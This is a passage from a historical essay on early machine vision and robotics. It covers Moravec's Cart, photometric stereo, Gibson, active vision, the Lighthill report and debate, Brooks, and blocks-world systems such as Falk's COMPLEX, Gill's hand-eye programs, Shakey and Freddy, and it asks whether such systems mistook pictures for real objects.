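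The program never failed to notice a chair in front of the Cart, but it missed plain white cardboard shapes, a pyramid-like "tree" and a twenty-sided "rock", about half the time. Moravec had made them to match pictures from a drawing program, and called this "a terrible mistake". At 10 to 15 metres, the program found the shapes reliably by their outlines against a steady background. Closer up, the background shifted too much between pictures, and the blank faces had nothing to track. The program usually found five to ten points to track on a chair, but two to four at best on a cardboard shape.

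Moravec found it ironic that his program did badly among plain, flat-faced solids, the only surroundings in which Shakey could work. He suggested combining the two methods, so that an edge finder could follow the outline of a plain object in both pictures while his own method handled textured surfaces.

Parallax wasn't the only cause of the collisions. Each time, the nine pictures had given correct distances for a few points on the obstacle, but the program discarded these points because it couldn't find them again after the Cart had moved. Moravec concluded that keeping them for route planning would have prevented the worst misses but introduced a few imaginary obstacles.

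### Changing the light

Plain surfaces suit extra images taken under different lighting. Horn and Ikeuchi, in *The Mechanical Manipulation of Randomly Oriented Parts*, describe a system that picked parts out of a bin. They rejected ordinary stereo as slow, complex, expensive and limited to certain kinds of images. Instead they used photometric stereo, which Robert Woodham had invented at MIT. They kept the camera still and took three pictures, each with a lamp in a different place.

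The brightness of a matte patch depends on how much light the surface reflects and on the angle between the patch and the lamp. Three brightness values, one under each of three lamps, are enough to calculate the reflectance and the two numbers that describe which way the patch faces. Suppose white paper has brightness 90, 60 and 30 under the three lamps. Grey ink that reflects a third as much light has brightness 30, 20 and 10. The proportions are the same because the ink and the paper face the same way, so the method would find a flat surface with a mark on it. Two faces of a plain block would have different proportions.

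The method gives directions but not distances. To find the distance, the arm moved along the line of sight to the chosen part until the part interrupted an infrared beam between the two sides of the gripper. The system also needed lamps it could control, and it had to deal with shadows and with light reflected from one part onto another.

### Gibson's moving observer

The psychologist J. J. Gibson made a more general case against the still image. His unpublished manuscript *The Psychology of Representation* (1969) lists the conditions for a picture to match a scene exactly. The viewer must use one eye, keep it still, place it at one particular point and look through an opening that hides the surroundings. Gibson retells the ancient story of the painter Zeuxis, whose painted grapes were so lifelike that birds pecked at them, and suspects that all such stories are "pardonable exaggerations".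 A camera on a fixed mount always meets the first two conditions, so a robot using one would be much easier to fool with a picture than a bird would be.

Like Gregory, Gibson thought that an ordinary viewer sees both the picture and what it shows. His example is a photograph of a road and trees that covers part of a wall. Someone standing at the right point may judge a tree to be a hundred paces away and the photograph three. The light from the room shows where the photograph is, and the light from the photograph shows where the tree is.

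Gibson had come to think that the light reaching a moving observer contains enough information to specify the surfaces around them. According to *Gibson's Ecological View of Psychology*, he got the idea from pilots landing on fields, who can judge height and speed from how the view streams past. In his view, the observer looks around and picks out the properties of the light that stay constant as the view changes, and so doesn't need the guesses that Gregory described.

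The seven-month-olds misjudged which object was nearer only when one eye was covered, which supports Gibson on this point. The Cart's record is less favourable. Its moving camera supplied the changing images, but to extract whatever information they held, the machine had to find the same point in two of them, which was slow and often went wrong.

Gibson's theory does fit the Cart's trouble with white cardboard. In another unpublished manuscript, *Outline of Present Evidence for a Stimulus-Information Theory*, Gibson (1963) proposed that a textured area in the view specifies a surface, while an area without texture specifies "nothing".

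### Active vision

In the 1980s, several researchers began a research programme on controlling the camera. Harry Barrow and Robin Popplestone, who helped build the Edinburgh robot, had suggested earlier that a machine could resolve ambiguities by walking round an object or prodding it. In *Revisiting active perception* (2017), Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos say that the pair offered no method for this and that the field let the idea fade. This gives the pair slightly too little credit, since the Edinburgh robot did feel for things it couldn't recognise.

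In *Active Perception and Exploratory Robotics*, Bajcsy (1989) criticised most work on machine perception for analysing data that a sensor had collected passively. "We do not just see, we look," she wrote. In her sense, an ordinary camera becomes an active sensor when the program changes its position, focus or other settings according to what it has understood so far. The sensor doesn't have to send out a beam, as a laser range finder does. Bajcsy also argued that vision alone generally can't show whether two touching objects can be separated, so the robot has to push or pull them. Her group's system alternated between looking at a pile and removing things from it, which made the next view simpler.

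Aloimonos, Weiss and Bandyopadhyay called an observer active if it controls the geometry of its own sensors to get better results. They showed mathematically that some problems with no unique solution for a still camera have one for a moving camera. VisionBib's bibliography *Active Vision, Camera Calibration, Mobile Robots, Navigation, Road Following* comments that part of the benefit seems to come from having more images to analyse. Dana Ballard's "animate vision" concentrated on gaze. A robot that keeps its camera pointed at one spot while it moves can describe everything else relative to that spot. Points behind the spot drift one way in the image and points in front of it drift the other, so the robot can tell which are nearer without calculating distances.

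Bajcsy and colleagues now reserve the term "active perception" for systems that know why they want to sense something, which excludes fixed routines. By that standard, a robot can tell a drawing from a block without active perception. The Cart's routine of taking nine pictures at every stop, whatever it had seen, would be enough, and so would a fixed pair of cameras. Choosing where to look matters more when extra measurements take a lot of computing, as they did for the Cart, which needed an hour of computer time for every few metres. But a robot that measures only when it has a reason to first needs some sign that the block might be a drawing. Deciding when to check takes the kind of knowledge that the MIT group wanted to give its programs.

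### The MIT reply

Minsky and Papert knew about these methods and had some of them working in their own laboratory. Besides stereo, motion and focus, they mentioned holography and optical radar, but they warned researchers not to let these distract them from the deeper problem. They wanted to match the versatility of human vision and were struck by its "passiveness", meaning how much people can see without preparing a scene or interacting with it. Because people understand photographs well, the group chose to work on recovering solid structure from a single picture.

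People can describe a distant street from a single photograph, even though moving a camera around the flat photograph would reveal nothing more about the street. A single picture can therefore be useful, but this does not solve the problem of the drawing. Someone who understands a photograph of a block knows what it shows and also knows that there is no block to pick up. A program could become excellent at identifying what a picture shows without getting any better at recognizing that the object is not there.

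They also argued that every method fails on some surfaces. Stereo works badly on featureless surfaces and curved boundaries, and motion can give misleading results on plain or shiny objects. On a shiny object, a highlight slides across the surface as the camera moves, so its shift gives the wrong distance. Stereo and focus both need visible detail. Another of Horn's programs, which calculated the shape of a surface from its shading in one picture, needed a surface of uniform colour instead. It reconstructed a sphere well when the colour was uniform and the light came from a compact source.

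A plain matte ball and a good photograph of it show how hard it can be to combine these methods. The shading program would report a ball in both cases. Stereo has nothing to match inside either outline. The outline is little help, because the visible edge of a ball is a flat circle, so from two nearby viewpoints it shifts almost like the edge of a disc. Moving the lamp would distinguish them, because only the bright patch on the real ball would move with it.

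## The view that success with blocks proved little about sight

Minsky and Papert wanted to give the programs more knowledge, and Baumgart and Bajcsy wanted to give them more images. In both proposals, a program that finds blocks is an early stage of machine vision. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the mathematician James Lighthill and the roboticist Rodney Brooks doubted this. They thought a program's success with a few blocks on a table might be poor evidence about seeing in an ordinary room.

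### Dreyfus on small worlds

In the introduction to the 1979 edition of his book *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus attacked the MIT group's plan to program one small area of life, or micro-world, at a time. The plan works only if small areas add up to larger ones, as they often do in physics. Someone who understands a pendulum in a vacuum can add air resistance later, because the same laws apply with or without air.

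Dreyfus denied that everyday life divides up in this way. To understand a purchase in a shop, for example, a person needs some idea of money, ownership and why people want things, and understanding those takes further knowledge of the everyday world. Researchers had cut the table of blocks off from that world to make the problem manageable. Dreyfus concluded that the table wasn't a small piece of the everyday world, and that no number of similar setups would add up to that world.

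John McCarthy, who led artificial intelligence research at Stanford, knew how much researchers had left out by working with blocks. In his unfinished note *Problems with the Blocks World*, he imagines a robot that joins a group of people to build a house and share the profit. It will invest up to $10,000 and six months of work, valued at $20 an hour. Nobody could program it to understand its partners' motives well enough to bargain with them, so McCarthy makes it a servant. He also replaces English with an artificial language, because nobody could program free conversation. He meant to go on simplifying until he reached the blocks problem that programs had solved. McCarthy saw each thing he removed as a problem for later research, but Dreyfus thought researchers couldn't restore these things one at a time, because each depends on the rest.

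Dreyfus's argument applies to some parts of seeing better than others. Nine-month-old infants can work out solid structure from a photograph before they know what pictures are for, so recovering shape probably doesn't require much knowledge of human life. Recognising that somebody has drawn a block on paper does require some, so a drawing is a better example for Dreyfus than a block in poor light. In 1992, however, he used the tank story as his example with pictures.

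### Lighthill's report

Lighthill was Lucasian Professor of Applied Mathematics at Cambridge and an authority on fluid dynamics. The chairman of the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, asked him for an outsider's opinion of artificial intelligence. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and finished in July 1972. The council published his survey the next year with several replies, all of which appear in Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report*.

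Lighthill saw respectable if disappointing progress in advanced automation and in computer studies of the nervous system. He put most of the remaining work under "building robots", which he thought worthwhile mainly for its contribution to the other two fields. By a robot he meant a device that mimics human abilities without replacing people in any useful job.

His direct evidence about vision is brief. He reports that programs needed a great deal of computer time to distinguish everyday objects of very different shapes "against a far from noisy background". It had proved "repellingly formidable" to engineer even the hand-eye coordination that an octopus can learn. Some researchers had stopped using cameras and instead gave their programs statements about where the blocks were.

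Lighthill complained more broadly that programs for solving problems in games and table-top worlds worked only when their programmers had put in a lot of human knowledge about the particular problem, so success with one problem gave little reason to expect success with another. McCarthy replied in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that finding ways to represent such knowledge was a central research problem, and that Lighthill had overlooked it.

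Lighthill's general explanation for the disappointments was the combinatorial explosion. A program with n choices at every step faces nʳ possible sequences over r steps, so ten choices give 100,000 sequences over five steps and 10 billion over ten. Lighthill expected this growth to overwhelm any general program in a larger world. Waltz's line labelling, from the same year as Lighthill's survey, is a partial counterexample, but it relies on flat faces, so it doesn't show how to avoid the explosion in an ordinary room.

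Lighthill mentions pictures in an odd passage where he wonders whether men build robots to make up for being unable to give birth. As evidence, he notes that most robots inhabit a child's world, where they play games, build towers of bricks and "recognise pictures in drawing-books (bear on rug with ball)". The robot's task here is to recognise the picture, and the passage doesn't describe a robot mistaking it for a real bear. None of the published replies mentions a robot fooled by a picture either.

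For comparison, Lighthill cited a success of conventional engineering, an automatic landing system for aircraft. The authorities had required evidence that it would fail less than once in ten million landings. McCarthy pointed out that the system had radio signals to guide it and a straight runway guaranteed to be clear, and that landing on a dirt strip with potholes and cows would be a different problem. So Lighthill's example also depended on conditions that people had arranged. This didn't make it a bad landing system, because airlines land at airports and nobody claimed it could see.

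### The Edinburgh robot and the television debate

Lighthill's published survey doesn't assess Freddy, the Edinburgh assembly robot, although Freddy was the obvious British target. Lighthill removed all his specific comments on British research before publication. His survey also predates the Edinburgh group's published accounts of the assembly work.

Donald Michie, who founded the Edinburgh group, gave two accounts of how closely Lighthill had looked at its robotics work. In his 1973 reply, he asked why Lighthill had not "asked to see the experimental robotics work" when he visited, if he meant to judge it. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Michie (1990) recalled that Lighthill did ask to see the robot, but didn't want the project leaders to run or explain it. In both accounts, Lighthill didn't see a proper demonstration.

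In June 1973 Lighthill debated the subject with Michie, McCarthy and Gregory at the Royal Institution in London. The BBC televised the debate, and AIAI, University of Edinburgh's *BBC TV* (2017) provides the recording. In his notes for the debate, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), McCarthy suggested that it might be more useful to psychoanalyse the decision to have a specialist in fluids judge artificial intelligence.

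McCarthy (1990), in *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap*, recalls an exchange that was cut from the televised debate. He had pointed out that scientists had studied turbulence, the irregular motion of fluids, for a hundred years without fully understanding it, and Lighthill replied that it was time to give up on turbulence. McCarthy was "completely floored" and regretted the cut, because the remark showed how readily Lighthill would abandon a science. McCarthy was writing 17 years later and misdated the debate to 1974, so the wording may not be exact.

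### Brooks and the photograph

Brooks, who worked at MIT, aimed his criticism more directly at perception. His 1991 paper *Intelligence without Representation* discusses a standard puzzle in which a hungry person has to use a chair to reach some bananas. Researchers gave planning programs a few symbols for the person, the chair and the bananas instead of a photograph of the room, though a young child could look at a photograph and suggest what to do. For Brooks, the hard part was deciding which things in the room mattered and how to describe them, and the researchers had done that before the program started.

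Brooks used a photograph of a room as an example, but he complained that programs couldn't make sense of such pictures. A machine that described the room correctly would have impressed him.

His criticism applies most clearly to SEE, because a person had found every line before the program started. The criticism is weaker against the hand-eye systems at MIT and Stanford, whose programs extracted lines from camera images, although people had chosen plain blocks and good lighting.

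Brooks also thought that a simplified world affects a robot's whole design. If one part of a program depends on clean lines, the parts that use its results come to depend on them too. The designers may then have to rebuild everything when they move to ordinary scenes. He preferred to build complete robots that did very little and test them in ordinary surroundings from the start.

Mackworth, who had defended the blocks world in 1975, later agreed with part of this view, writing in *On Seeing Robots* that "our idealizations and simple worlds can lead us astray." He accepts Brooks's diagnosis that dividing a robot into separate modules for perception, reasoning and action doesn't scale up, but rejects his remedy. The older approach, he writes, assumes that the robot's knowledge is complete and correct, that nothing moves unless the robot moves it, that no other agents are present, and that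 every action has a predictable result. In such a world a robot needs to look only once, before it starts. For a robot playing football, most of these assumptions would prove false within seconds.

### When a failure undermines a success

People often shorten the critics' case to an inference in three steps:

1. A system succeeds under conditions that its builders chose.
2. A slight change in those conditions defeats it.
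3. Its success was therefore not evidence of the ability that its builders claimed.

A system is called brittle if the first two steps of the argument are true of it. Whether the third step follows depends on how the system succeeded and what its builders claimed.

A success is evidence of an ability if a system that has the ability is more likely to succeed than one that lacks it. Suppose a program that can detect solids passes a test nine times out of ten, while a program that only looks for Y-shaped junctions passes one time in ten. A pass then favours solid detection by nine to one. But if the test table holds only blocks, looking for junctions may also work nine times out of ten, in which case a pass favours neither explanation.

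The inference holds when the change reveals a shortcut of this kind. Dietterich's classifier, for example, relied on bubbles, so its score was poor evidence that it could recognise insects.

Mistaking a picture of a block for a real one doesn't show that a program can't see if a system that could see would have made the same mistake. No program or person given only a single image could tell a block from an exactly matched photograph of one. A pencil drawing on a sheet with a visible border is a fairer test, because the border is evidence that the block is only drawn.

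A failure on a changed scene counts against a program only if its builders claimed it could handle such scenes. Roberts claimed that his program could handle almost any arrangement of flat-faced objects. That includes the wedge on a box that Mackworth used against it, so that failure counts. A teddy bear has no flat faces, so failing on one would only confirm a limit Roberts had already stated.

If a program is supposed to detect blocks on a table, reporting a block when there is only a drawing of one is a serious failure. That mistake doesn't count against the claim that the program can work out a solid's shape from its outline.

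### In defence of simple worlds

Mackworth conceded in 1975 that the assumption of a world made entirely of flat surfaces "obviously does not hold". He defended it because it kept what he considered the essential parts of the problem and had been very productive. As one example, he described how SEE's failures led to a better method. Guzman-Arenas kept adding rules to SEE as counterexamples turned up, and Mackworth took this as a sign of a basic flaw. SEE went straight from shapes in the picture to conclusions about solids, without working out what each line depicted.

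Mackworth illustrates the flaw with a line drawing of a simple house. The drawing could show a single solid, a pyramid on a brick, or two wedges pushed together. SEE finds only the single solid, while line labelling can find all three. In a world this simple, researchers could trace a mistake to its cause and correct the theory.

This is good evidence that the blocks world was useful for studying solids. But Mackworth's list of essentials doesn't include marks on surfaces, so a program could handle everything on the list and still be unable to recognise a drawing.

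In his notes for the debate, McCarthy compared chess to the fruit fly, a simple animal from which biologists learned a great deal about heredity, and asked, "Would Lighthill advocate doing genetics on elephants?" Michie compared robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories of flight. Both comparisons depend on knowing that results from one case will apply to another. Flies and elephants inherit traits by much the same mechanism, and engineers have rules for applying measurements on a model wing to a full-sized one. Michie admitted that the equivalent science for artificial intelligence was "at a primitive stage". Without it, nobody could predict which lessons from blocks would apply to other objects.

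In his reply to Lighthill, Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, gave a better reason for using real robots. A machine that takes its input directly from the world can expose problems that researchers would otherwise solve for it without noticing. He wrote that nobody had realised how messy most visual input is until researchers tried to process raw camera images of solid objects. By this reasoning, the difficulties Lighthill counted against the robots were among their most useful results.

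McCarthy (1973), in *General Line Concerning Lighthill Report*, credits the robot projects with another negative result. Many researchers had treated vision as sorting images into a fixed set of categories. A robot can't work out where to grip a block from the label "block" alone, and McCarthy thought it had taken the robot projects to "kill" that approach. He was right that a robot needs more than a label, but wrong to dismiss learning from examples. Neural networks trained on examples now dominate computer vision, and many of them output the positions and outlines of objects as well as their names.

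McCarthy also agreed with some of the criticism. In his review, he complains of a "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and publishes the fact without explaining what made it possible. Such a demonstration does little to help readers judge whether the program would work elsewhere.

Minsky later criticised robot builders for a reason nearly opposite to Brooks's. In Web of Stories' *Why can't machines do things that babies can?*, recorded in 2011, he argues that progress would have been much faster if researchers had simulated robots as stick figures. One computer could then have served 20 students. A physical robot, he says, might work for three hours a day, and one student might spend six weeks on an experiment that a simulation could run in five minutes.

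This argument is fair for planning and movement but much weaker for vision, because a simulated camera shows only what the programmer thought to include. Researchers working only with stick figures would have had little chance of discovering Sutherland's messy images.

### What happened to the money

Lighthill's survey made no costed recommendations, and he supported work on automation and on the nervous system. The Science Research Council had already endorsed a review by its own computing committee that marked machine intelligence for more support. According to Michie, the Freddy project was cancelled in February 1973, two months before the survey was published, so the published version can't have caused the decision. Michie blames the private version, which officials had been reading since 1972, but he is not a neutral witness because Freddy was his own project.

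There is better evidence for the wider damage in Britain. Chilton Computing describes a "massive loss of confidence" in artificial intelligence among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. Michie says the collapse of funding drove trained researchers abroad, though he gives no figures. The next major national effort followed a meeting in September 1982 and became part of a government computing programme called Alvey. Its organisers used the name "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems", which Michie believes they chose to avoid the words "artificial intelligence".

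Research in the field continued in Britain after Lighthill's survey, and the University of Edinburgh's *History of AI at Edinburgh* treats 1973 as the end of the first of four periods. McCarthy doubted that the survey had done much harm outside Britain. In the United States, he blamed the Mansfield Amendment for pushing laboratories towards short-term projects. That law, from the early 1970s, required the Defense Department to fund only research with direct military relevance.

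Researchers had also begun to move away from cameras and mechanical hands before Lighthill's survey appeared. In it, he reported that many theorists no longer thought they needed a physical robot to study reasoning. Interest in joining perception closely to action revived in the 1980s, when Brooks and others began putting robots into unsimplified surroundings.

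## What happened when light, surfaces and clutter changed

A drawing of a block might be a special trick that has little to do with how a program copes with ordinary scenes. If it instead exposed a general weakness, a shadow or a badly placed lamp should have caused trouble too. The people who built the systems recorded much of what went wrong with real camera images in their laboratories' reports, which helps to settle the question.

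### Three white cubes under one lamp

Even a very plain scene produced confusing evidence. Minsky and Papert describe measurements that Arnold Griffith made of three cubes at MIT. The cubes were painted dull white and stood against a dark background, lit by a concentrated lamp above and to the right of the camera. Griffith graphed the brightness at 1,000 points along each of three horizontal lines across the picture.

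The raw graphs were hard to read, so he used a smoothed second derivative, which picks out abrupt changes. For three neighbouring brightness values a, b and c, the simplest version is a − 2b + c. If the brightness climbs steadily, as in 10, 12, 14, the result is 0, so evenly shaded faces produce no signal. A sudden step such as 10, 10, 50, 50 gives 40 and then −40. A thin highlight such as 10, 10, 14, 10, 10 gives 4, −8 and 4, which is weaker and symmetrical.

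The processed graphs contained signals from all of these:

- the outer edge of a cube against the background;
- a highlight along the front edge of one cube;
- the crack between the two lower cubes;
- a reflection of the upper cube in the top of a lower one, which was strong despite the dull paint because the camera saw that surface at a low angle;
- a spot of dirt on a corner;
- the edges of two shadows on the background, one of them blurred.

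A program that looks for abrupt changes in brightness will find the reflection, the dirt and the shadows, though none of them marks the boundary of a solid. The edge between two faces of the same cube often gave only a small signal, and its highlight was so narrow that a coarse scan could easily miss it. A threshold high enough to reject the dirt would therefore also reject real edges. Griffith's cubes were about as easy a subject as anyone could arrange, with no clutter, patterns or curved surfaces, so much of the difficulty came from the light.

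### Choosing the paint

Researchers at Stanford used paint as part of their remedy for equally bright faces. *Visual Feedback and Related Problems in Computer Controlled Hand Eye Coordination* (Gill, 1972) describes programs that used the camera to correct the arm while it grasped a cube, put it down or stacked it on another. The arm closed its fingers until one of them lightly touched the cube. The program then found a painted mark on the hand in the image, calculated how far the hand was from its correct position, and moved the hand, repeating these steps until the error was below a tenth of an inch.

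The vision program, called the corner finder, examined a window of only 18 by 18 points, placed where it predicted a corner, and counted how many points had each level of brightness. Two faces of different brightness produce two peaks in this count, and the edge runs between the points in one peak and those in the other. If the faces are almost equally bright, the peaks merge and the program finds no edge. A strip two or three points wide between two faces also caused problems, because its points were too few and varied too much in brightness to form their own peak.

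Gill tried to avoid the merging peaks by painting the faces of the cubes in different shades of grey. He needed at least three shades, and the two visible upright faces also had to differ from the background. He used heavy cubes and covered the table with a black rubber pad, because the upper cube sometimes pushed the lower one out of place as the arm set it down. Gill noted that a person would hold the lower cube still with the other hand.

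Under these conditions, Gill estimated that the corner finder worked more than 90 percent of the time, grasping and placing more than 85 percent, and stacking about 70 percent. The corner finder caused most of the stacking failures. Shadows could also cause the program to pick the wrong line as the bottom edge of the upper cube when several lines were close together. If attempts are independent, a 70 percent success rate means that three stackings in a row will all succeed about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

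Gill estimated these percentages from his experience of several hundred runs of each program and several thousand of the corner finder, but he kept no formal statistics. He hoped that his wishes had not biased the estimates and that he had not been "unconsciously 'doctoring' the conditions". He pointed out that an experimenter could reach a very high rate of success by choosing the conditions. The estimates are therefore a fair guide to how the system worked with his carefully painted cubes, but they are unlikely to show how well it would have worked with other people's cubes.

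### How one line changes the number of blocks

A missed or false line can change how many blocks a program reports. If two blocks stand side by side and the line finder misses the crack between their front faces, the two faces become one wide region that belongs with the tops of both blocks. A program that groups regions into solids, such as SEE, may then report one long block. If the line finder instead marks the edge of a shadow across the top of a block as a line, it divides one face into two regions, which the program may assign to different solids.

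Clutter makes a line finder more likely to miss something because there are more lines to find. If it detects each line with a probability of 0.95, and its misses are independent, it finds all nine lines of a single cube 63 percent of the time. For three separate cubes, with 27 lines, it finds them all only 25 percent of the time. Real misses aren't independent, because one badly placed lamp can hide several edges, but a program that requires a perfect drawing will still soon fail as the table fills up.

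Falk designed his Stanford program, COMPLEX, to work from imperfect drawings. It guessed which of its nine known solids were present and where they stood, drew the lines a camera should see, and compared them with the lines it had received. If a predicted line was missing, the program could search for it in the camera data with a more sensitive test. It accepted a solid if no more than three of its edges remained unconfirmed. With the 0.95 line finder, a cube would lose more than three of its nine lines less than once in a thousand pictures. But allowing three missing edges also makes the program more likely to accept a wrong guess.

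The scenes contained wooden blocks, painted flat white, on a black cloth. In one scene, a cube stood in front of a longer block, and the line finder missed three lines, so two pairs of faces each appeared as a single face. COMPLEX still identified both blocks and put them in the right positions. In another scene, so little of the rear block was visible that it could have been either of two lengths. The program first tried the longer one, predicted that its end would stick out behind the front block, found nothing there and switched to the shorter one.

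COMPLEX correctly analysed one drawing with two outline edges missing, but when an inner edge was missing as well, it split the front block into two objects. Falk could have added a rule for this case but chose not to, and he left readers to decide whether to blame the program or its input. In another scene, the program mistook the visible parts of two half-hidden blocks for the two ends of a single long one. No solid on its list was that long, so it recognised neither block.

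Blocks that leaned on one another caused a different problem, because COMPLEX was built on the assumption that every object lay flat on something. In one scene, a wedge and a block leaned together, and the program happened to identify both even though the assumption was wrong. In a second leaning scene, it treated a wedge as lying flat on the block below, found no known solid that fitted, and stopped with a message that recognition had failed. If a block in front hid the whole base of another, the program output a request for someone to turn the table or move the block.

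Falk presents thirteen scenes, and COMPLEX gave an acceptable description of nine. He chose the scenes to illustrate particular features and faults, so these figures don't measure how often the program would succeed in general. He reports that most of the interesting drawings first had to be "touched up" by a person, who deleted false lines or added missing ones. Even when a drawing needed no such changes, someone had to adjust the line-fitting program's settings by hand. His results support the claim that a program can interpret a drawing despite a few missing lines, but they don't show that the complete system, from camera to description, could handle a cluttered table without human help.

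### Copying a structure at MIT

MIT's best-known result with clutter came in 1970, when the group demonstrated a robot that copied a structure of blocks. Ambler and colleagues, citing an account by Patrick Winston, write that the MIT programs could copy an arbitrary structure of simple blocks if they had spare parts. This was a large advance in three years. In May 1967, according to the trade magazine Electronics (1967), Minsky explained that his machine could so far only stack identical blocks. It could distinguish them from the background, pick them up and make a tower. The next goal was to build a house with an arched roof, for which the machine would have to judge whether a block would fit a particular space.

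Minsky later gave a less flattering account of these years in *Part V. Levels of Mental Activities*, a draft chapter of his book *The Emotion Machine*. He recalled that the first block-building robot made "hundreds of different kinds of mistakes", such as trying to put blocks on top of themselves or two blocks in the same place. These mistakes came from a lack of common sense about objects, and better images would not have prevented them.

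Other mistakes began with the image. Minsky shows an enlarged picture of the lower front edge of an arch's top block, where the two surfaces that meet look almost identical. The group tried a dozen ways of finding edges, and none worked well alone. Combining several methods helped, both for edges and at each later stage. After several years the robot, which Minsky calls Builder, could look at an arch or tower and build another from a disorderly pile of blocks.

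Minsky nevertheless writes that the step-by-step design failed in the end because Builder still made too many mistakes. Information flowed only from the image towards the final description, so later stages couldn't correct earlier ones. The group then added paths in the other direction, which let knowledge about blocks guide the search for edges. He doesn't report how often Builder succeeded before or after the change, so we can't tell how much it reduced the errors. His account also agrees with what he and Papert had argued in 1969, and he may have remembered best the failures that fitted his theory.

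### Errors that grow from stage to stage

The Stanford Research Institute had the same trouble with its robot, Shakey. Nilsson, describing the robot as it was in early 1969, says the major difficulty in extending its vision was that errors passed from one stage to the next. The institute had begun work on a remedy much like MIT's vertical system, in which a high-level program would request another measurement when a result didn't fit the information it already had. Minsky's explanation looks much more convincing because two laboratories reported the same problem in machines built for different jobs.

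Shakey's world was a real room of boxes, wedges, walls and doorways, though Nilsson admits it was "rather antiseptic". The robot reduced each television picture to 120 by 120 points with 16 levels of brightness. It marked sharp changes in brightness, then compared every 7-by-7-point patch with 16 patterns, each a short line in a different direction. It grouped neighbouring line fragments that pointed the same way and discarded groups with too few fragments. It then fitted a long straight line to each remaining group and tried to close the gaps at the corners. The finished drawings often still had missing or extra lines.

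The institute coped with these errors by having the vision program use the drawing only to find empty floor. The robot might take a detour around a false line, such as the edge of a shadow, or run into an obstacle if the program missed a line. After a collision, it would try to get round the obstacle, then take a new picture and plan again. Shakey completed tasks such as pushing three objects to the same place, but Nilsson gives no figures for how often it succeeded.

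### Taking another picture

The Edinburgh robot, usually called Freddy, completed nine in ten assemblies successfully, although its vision was far from perfect. Its builders placed white parts on a black background, viewed them from overhead, and hoped to identify each part by laying a stored outline over the image. Even in this simple setting, distortions from the camera and from perspective made the method fail.

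One program recognised parts by comparing their outlines with stored descriptions. A person first showed the camera each part several times in every position in which it could rest, and the program recorded the outline as straight and curved segments, allowing for some variation between pictures. To recognise a part, the program listed the possible pairings between segments in the new picture and segments in the stored description. Two pairings were compatible if the segments had the same relation in the picture as in the description, such as the same distance and angle. The program then looked for the largest set of mutually compatible pairings. If the picture lacked one of six segments, the other five could still match, so a flaw in the outline didn't necessarily prevent recognition.

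The robot also had many chances to recover from mistakes. It could take up to 150 pictures while it built a toy car of seven parts and a toy ship of six from a single mixed heap. If it mistook a single part for a heap, it could still recognise the part when it looked again before trying to break the heap up. The builders considered a program that would repair doubtful matches by splitting or joining segments, but decided that taking a new picture would be a better use of the time.

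The robot did the final assembly by feel, without such protection. It followed a fixed list of movements and failed if the hand lost contact with a part or if something was badly out of place. Ambler and colleagues judged this stage less reliable than the one that used the camera. So vision was the more reliable part of the robot with the best documented success rate, largely because the program kept checking what it had done.

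### What people prepared for the machines

All of these systems depended on conditions that people had arranged. The table lists the main ones.

| System | Objects | Surroundings | Other preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT brightness study | Three dull white cubes | Dark background, one concentrated lamp | None reported |
| Falk's program | Nine known solids, painted flat white | Black cloth | A person corrected most of the interesting drawings and adjusted the line fitting |
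| Gill's programs | Mainly heavy cubes with faces in different greys | Black rubber pad | A painted mark on the hand; approximate positions known in advance; regular recalibration |
| Stanford Research Institute robot | Boxes and wedges | A bare indoor room | The vision program only had to find empty floor |
| Edinburgh's Freddy | Rigid, light-coloured parts, each with a few resting positions | Dark table, overhead camera | A person showed it every part and programmed the assembly |

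The builders themselves disclosed the arrangements described in every entry. Ambler and colleagues listed their assumptions and said their most significant simplification was avoiding three-dimensional shape. They complained that people criticised them both for refusing to use tricks that would make the robot faster and cheaper and for using tricks that made its task easier. Falk blamed his own carpentry for some of the errors, since his home-made blocks didn't quite match the measurements in the program. Minsky gives less detail about Builder's arrangements, saying little more than that the blocks were plain and wooden.

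Researchers prepared their blocks differently, which made some of their results harder to compare. Falk painted his blocks a uniform white, which tends to hide the edges between faces, and then wrote a program to cope with the missing lines. Gill painted the faces different greys so that the edges between them would be visible. A program with Gill's success rate on grey cubes might have done badly on Falk's white blocks.

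More importantly, nobody reported properly testing variation by repeating the same task under a different lamp or with unpainted blocks. Gill thought the system's complexity made such controlled experiments extremely difficult. Without them, the reports show which changes caused failures but not how quickly performance fell as conditions got worse. The lack of such tests also made it equally hard to prove or rebut Lighthill's complaint that success on one problem gave little reason to expect success on another.

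### Ordinary variation and deliberate deception

The programs failed too often and in too many ways for the drawing to have been their only weak point. Similar greys, a shadow or a leaning wedge could make a program fail when nobody was trying to fool it. People who use the drawing story to argue that early robot vision was brittle are right that it was, but Falk's missing edge is better evidence because anyone can look it up.

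Most of the recorded failures happened because the evidence from a real block was too poor, but a neat ink drawing supplies every line. More sensitive edge finding and a tolerance for missing lines would have made programs more reliable with real blocks, but no less likely to report a solid when shown a drawing.

Gill distinguished a program that gives up from one that achieves the wrong goal without detecting the error. He wanted the second kind of failure to be very rare, because it could undo earlier work or damage the equipment. When COMPLEX couldn't identify the leaning wedge, it stopped and reported a failure. A good drawing of a block would be more likely to produce a confident wrong answer, at least until the robot tried to grasp the block and its hand closed on nothing.

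Researchers seldom tested for such faults. Those that Falk, Gill, Nilsson and the Edinburgh group discuss arose by accident, from lamps, paint, noise and the way the blocks happened to lie. The closest researchers came to a deliberate trick with a real camera was at MIT, where Horn's focusing program had to find a cube that was present but camouflaged.

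## Whether learned vision still takes pictures for things

Roberts, Guzman-Arenas and Waltz wrote their programs' rules by hand. Most vision systems today are neural networks trained on very large sets of examples. No programmer writes a rule into such a network that every line is the edge of a solid, but the network may still learn a similar assumption if nearly all the boxes in its examples were real.

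The four views lead to different predictions about learned vision systems. If the failures come from having only a single image, they should persist in any network given only one, however much it has learned. If the early programs failed because they knew too little, such failures should become less common as training covers more of the world. If they failed because they measured too little, adding a second camera or a laser should solve the problem. Dreyfus and Brooks would expect systems that do well on standard tests to fail in new ways outside them.

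People often confuse three kinds of failure when they discuss such tests. A system can mistake a picture of a thing for the thing itself. It can mistake a written label on an object for the object's identity. It can also do badly because of an ordinary change in light, height or background. Only the first kind resembles the story of the robot and the drawing.

### One camera and two

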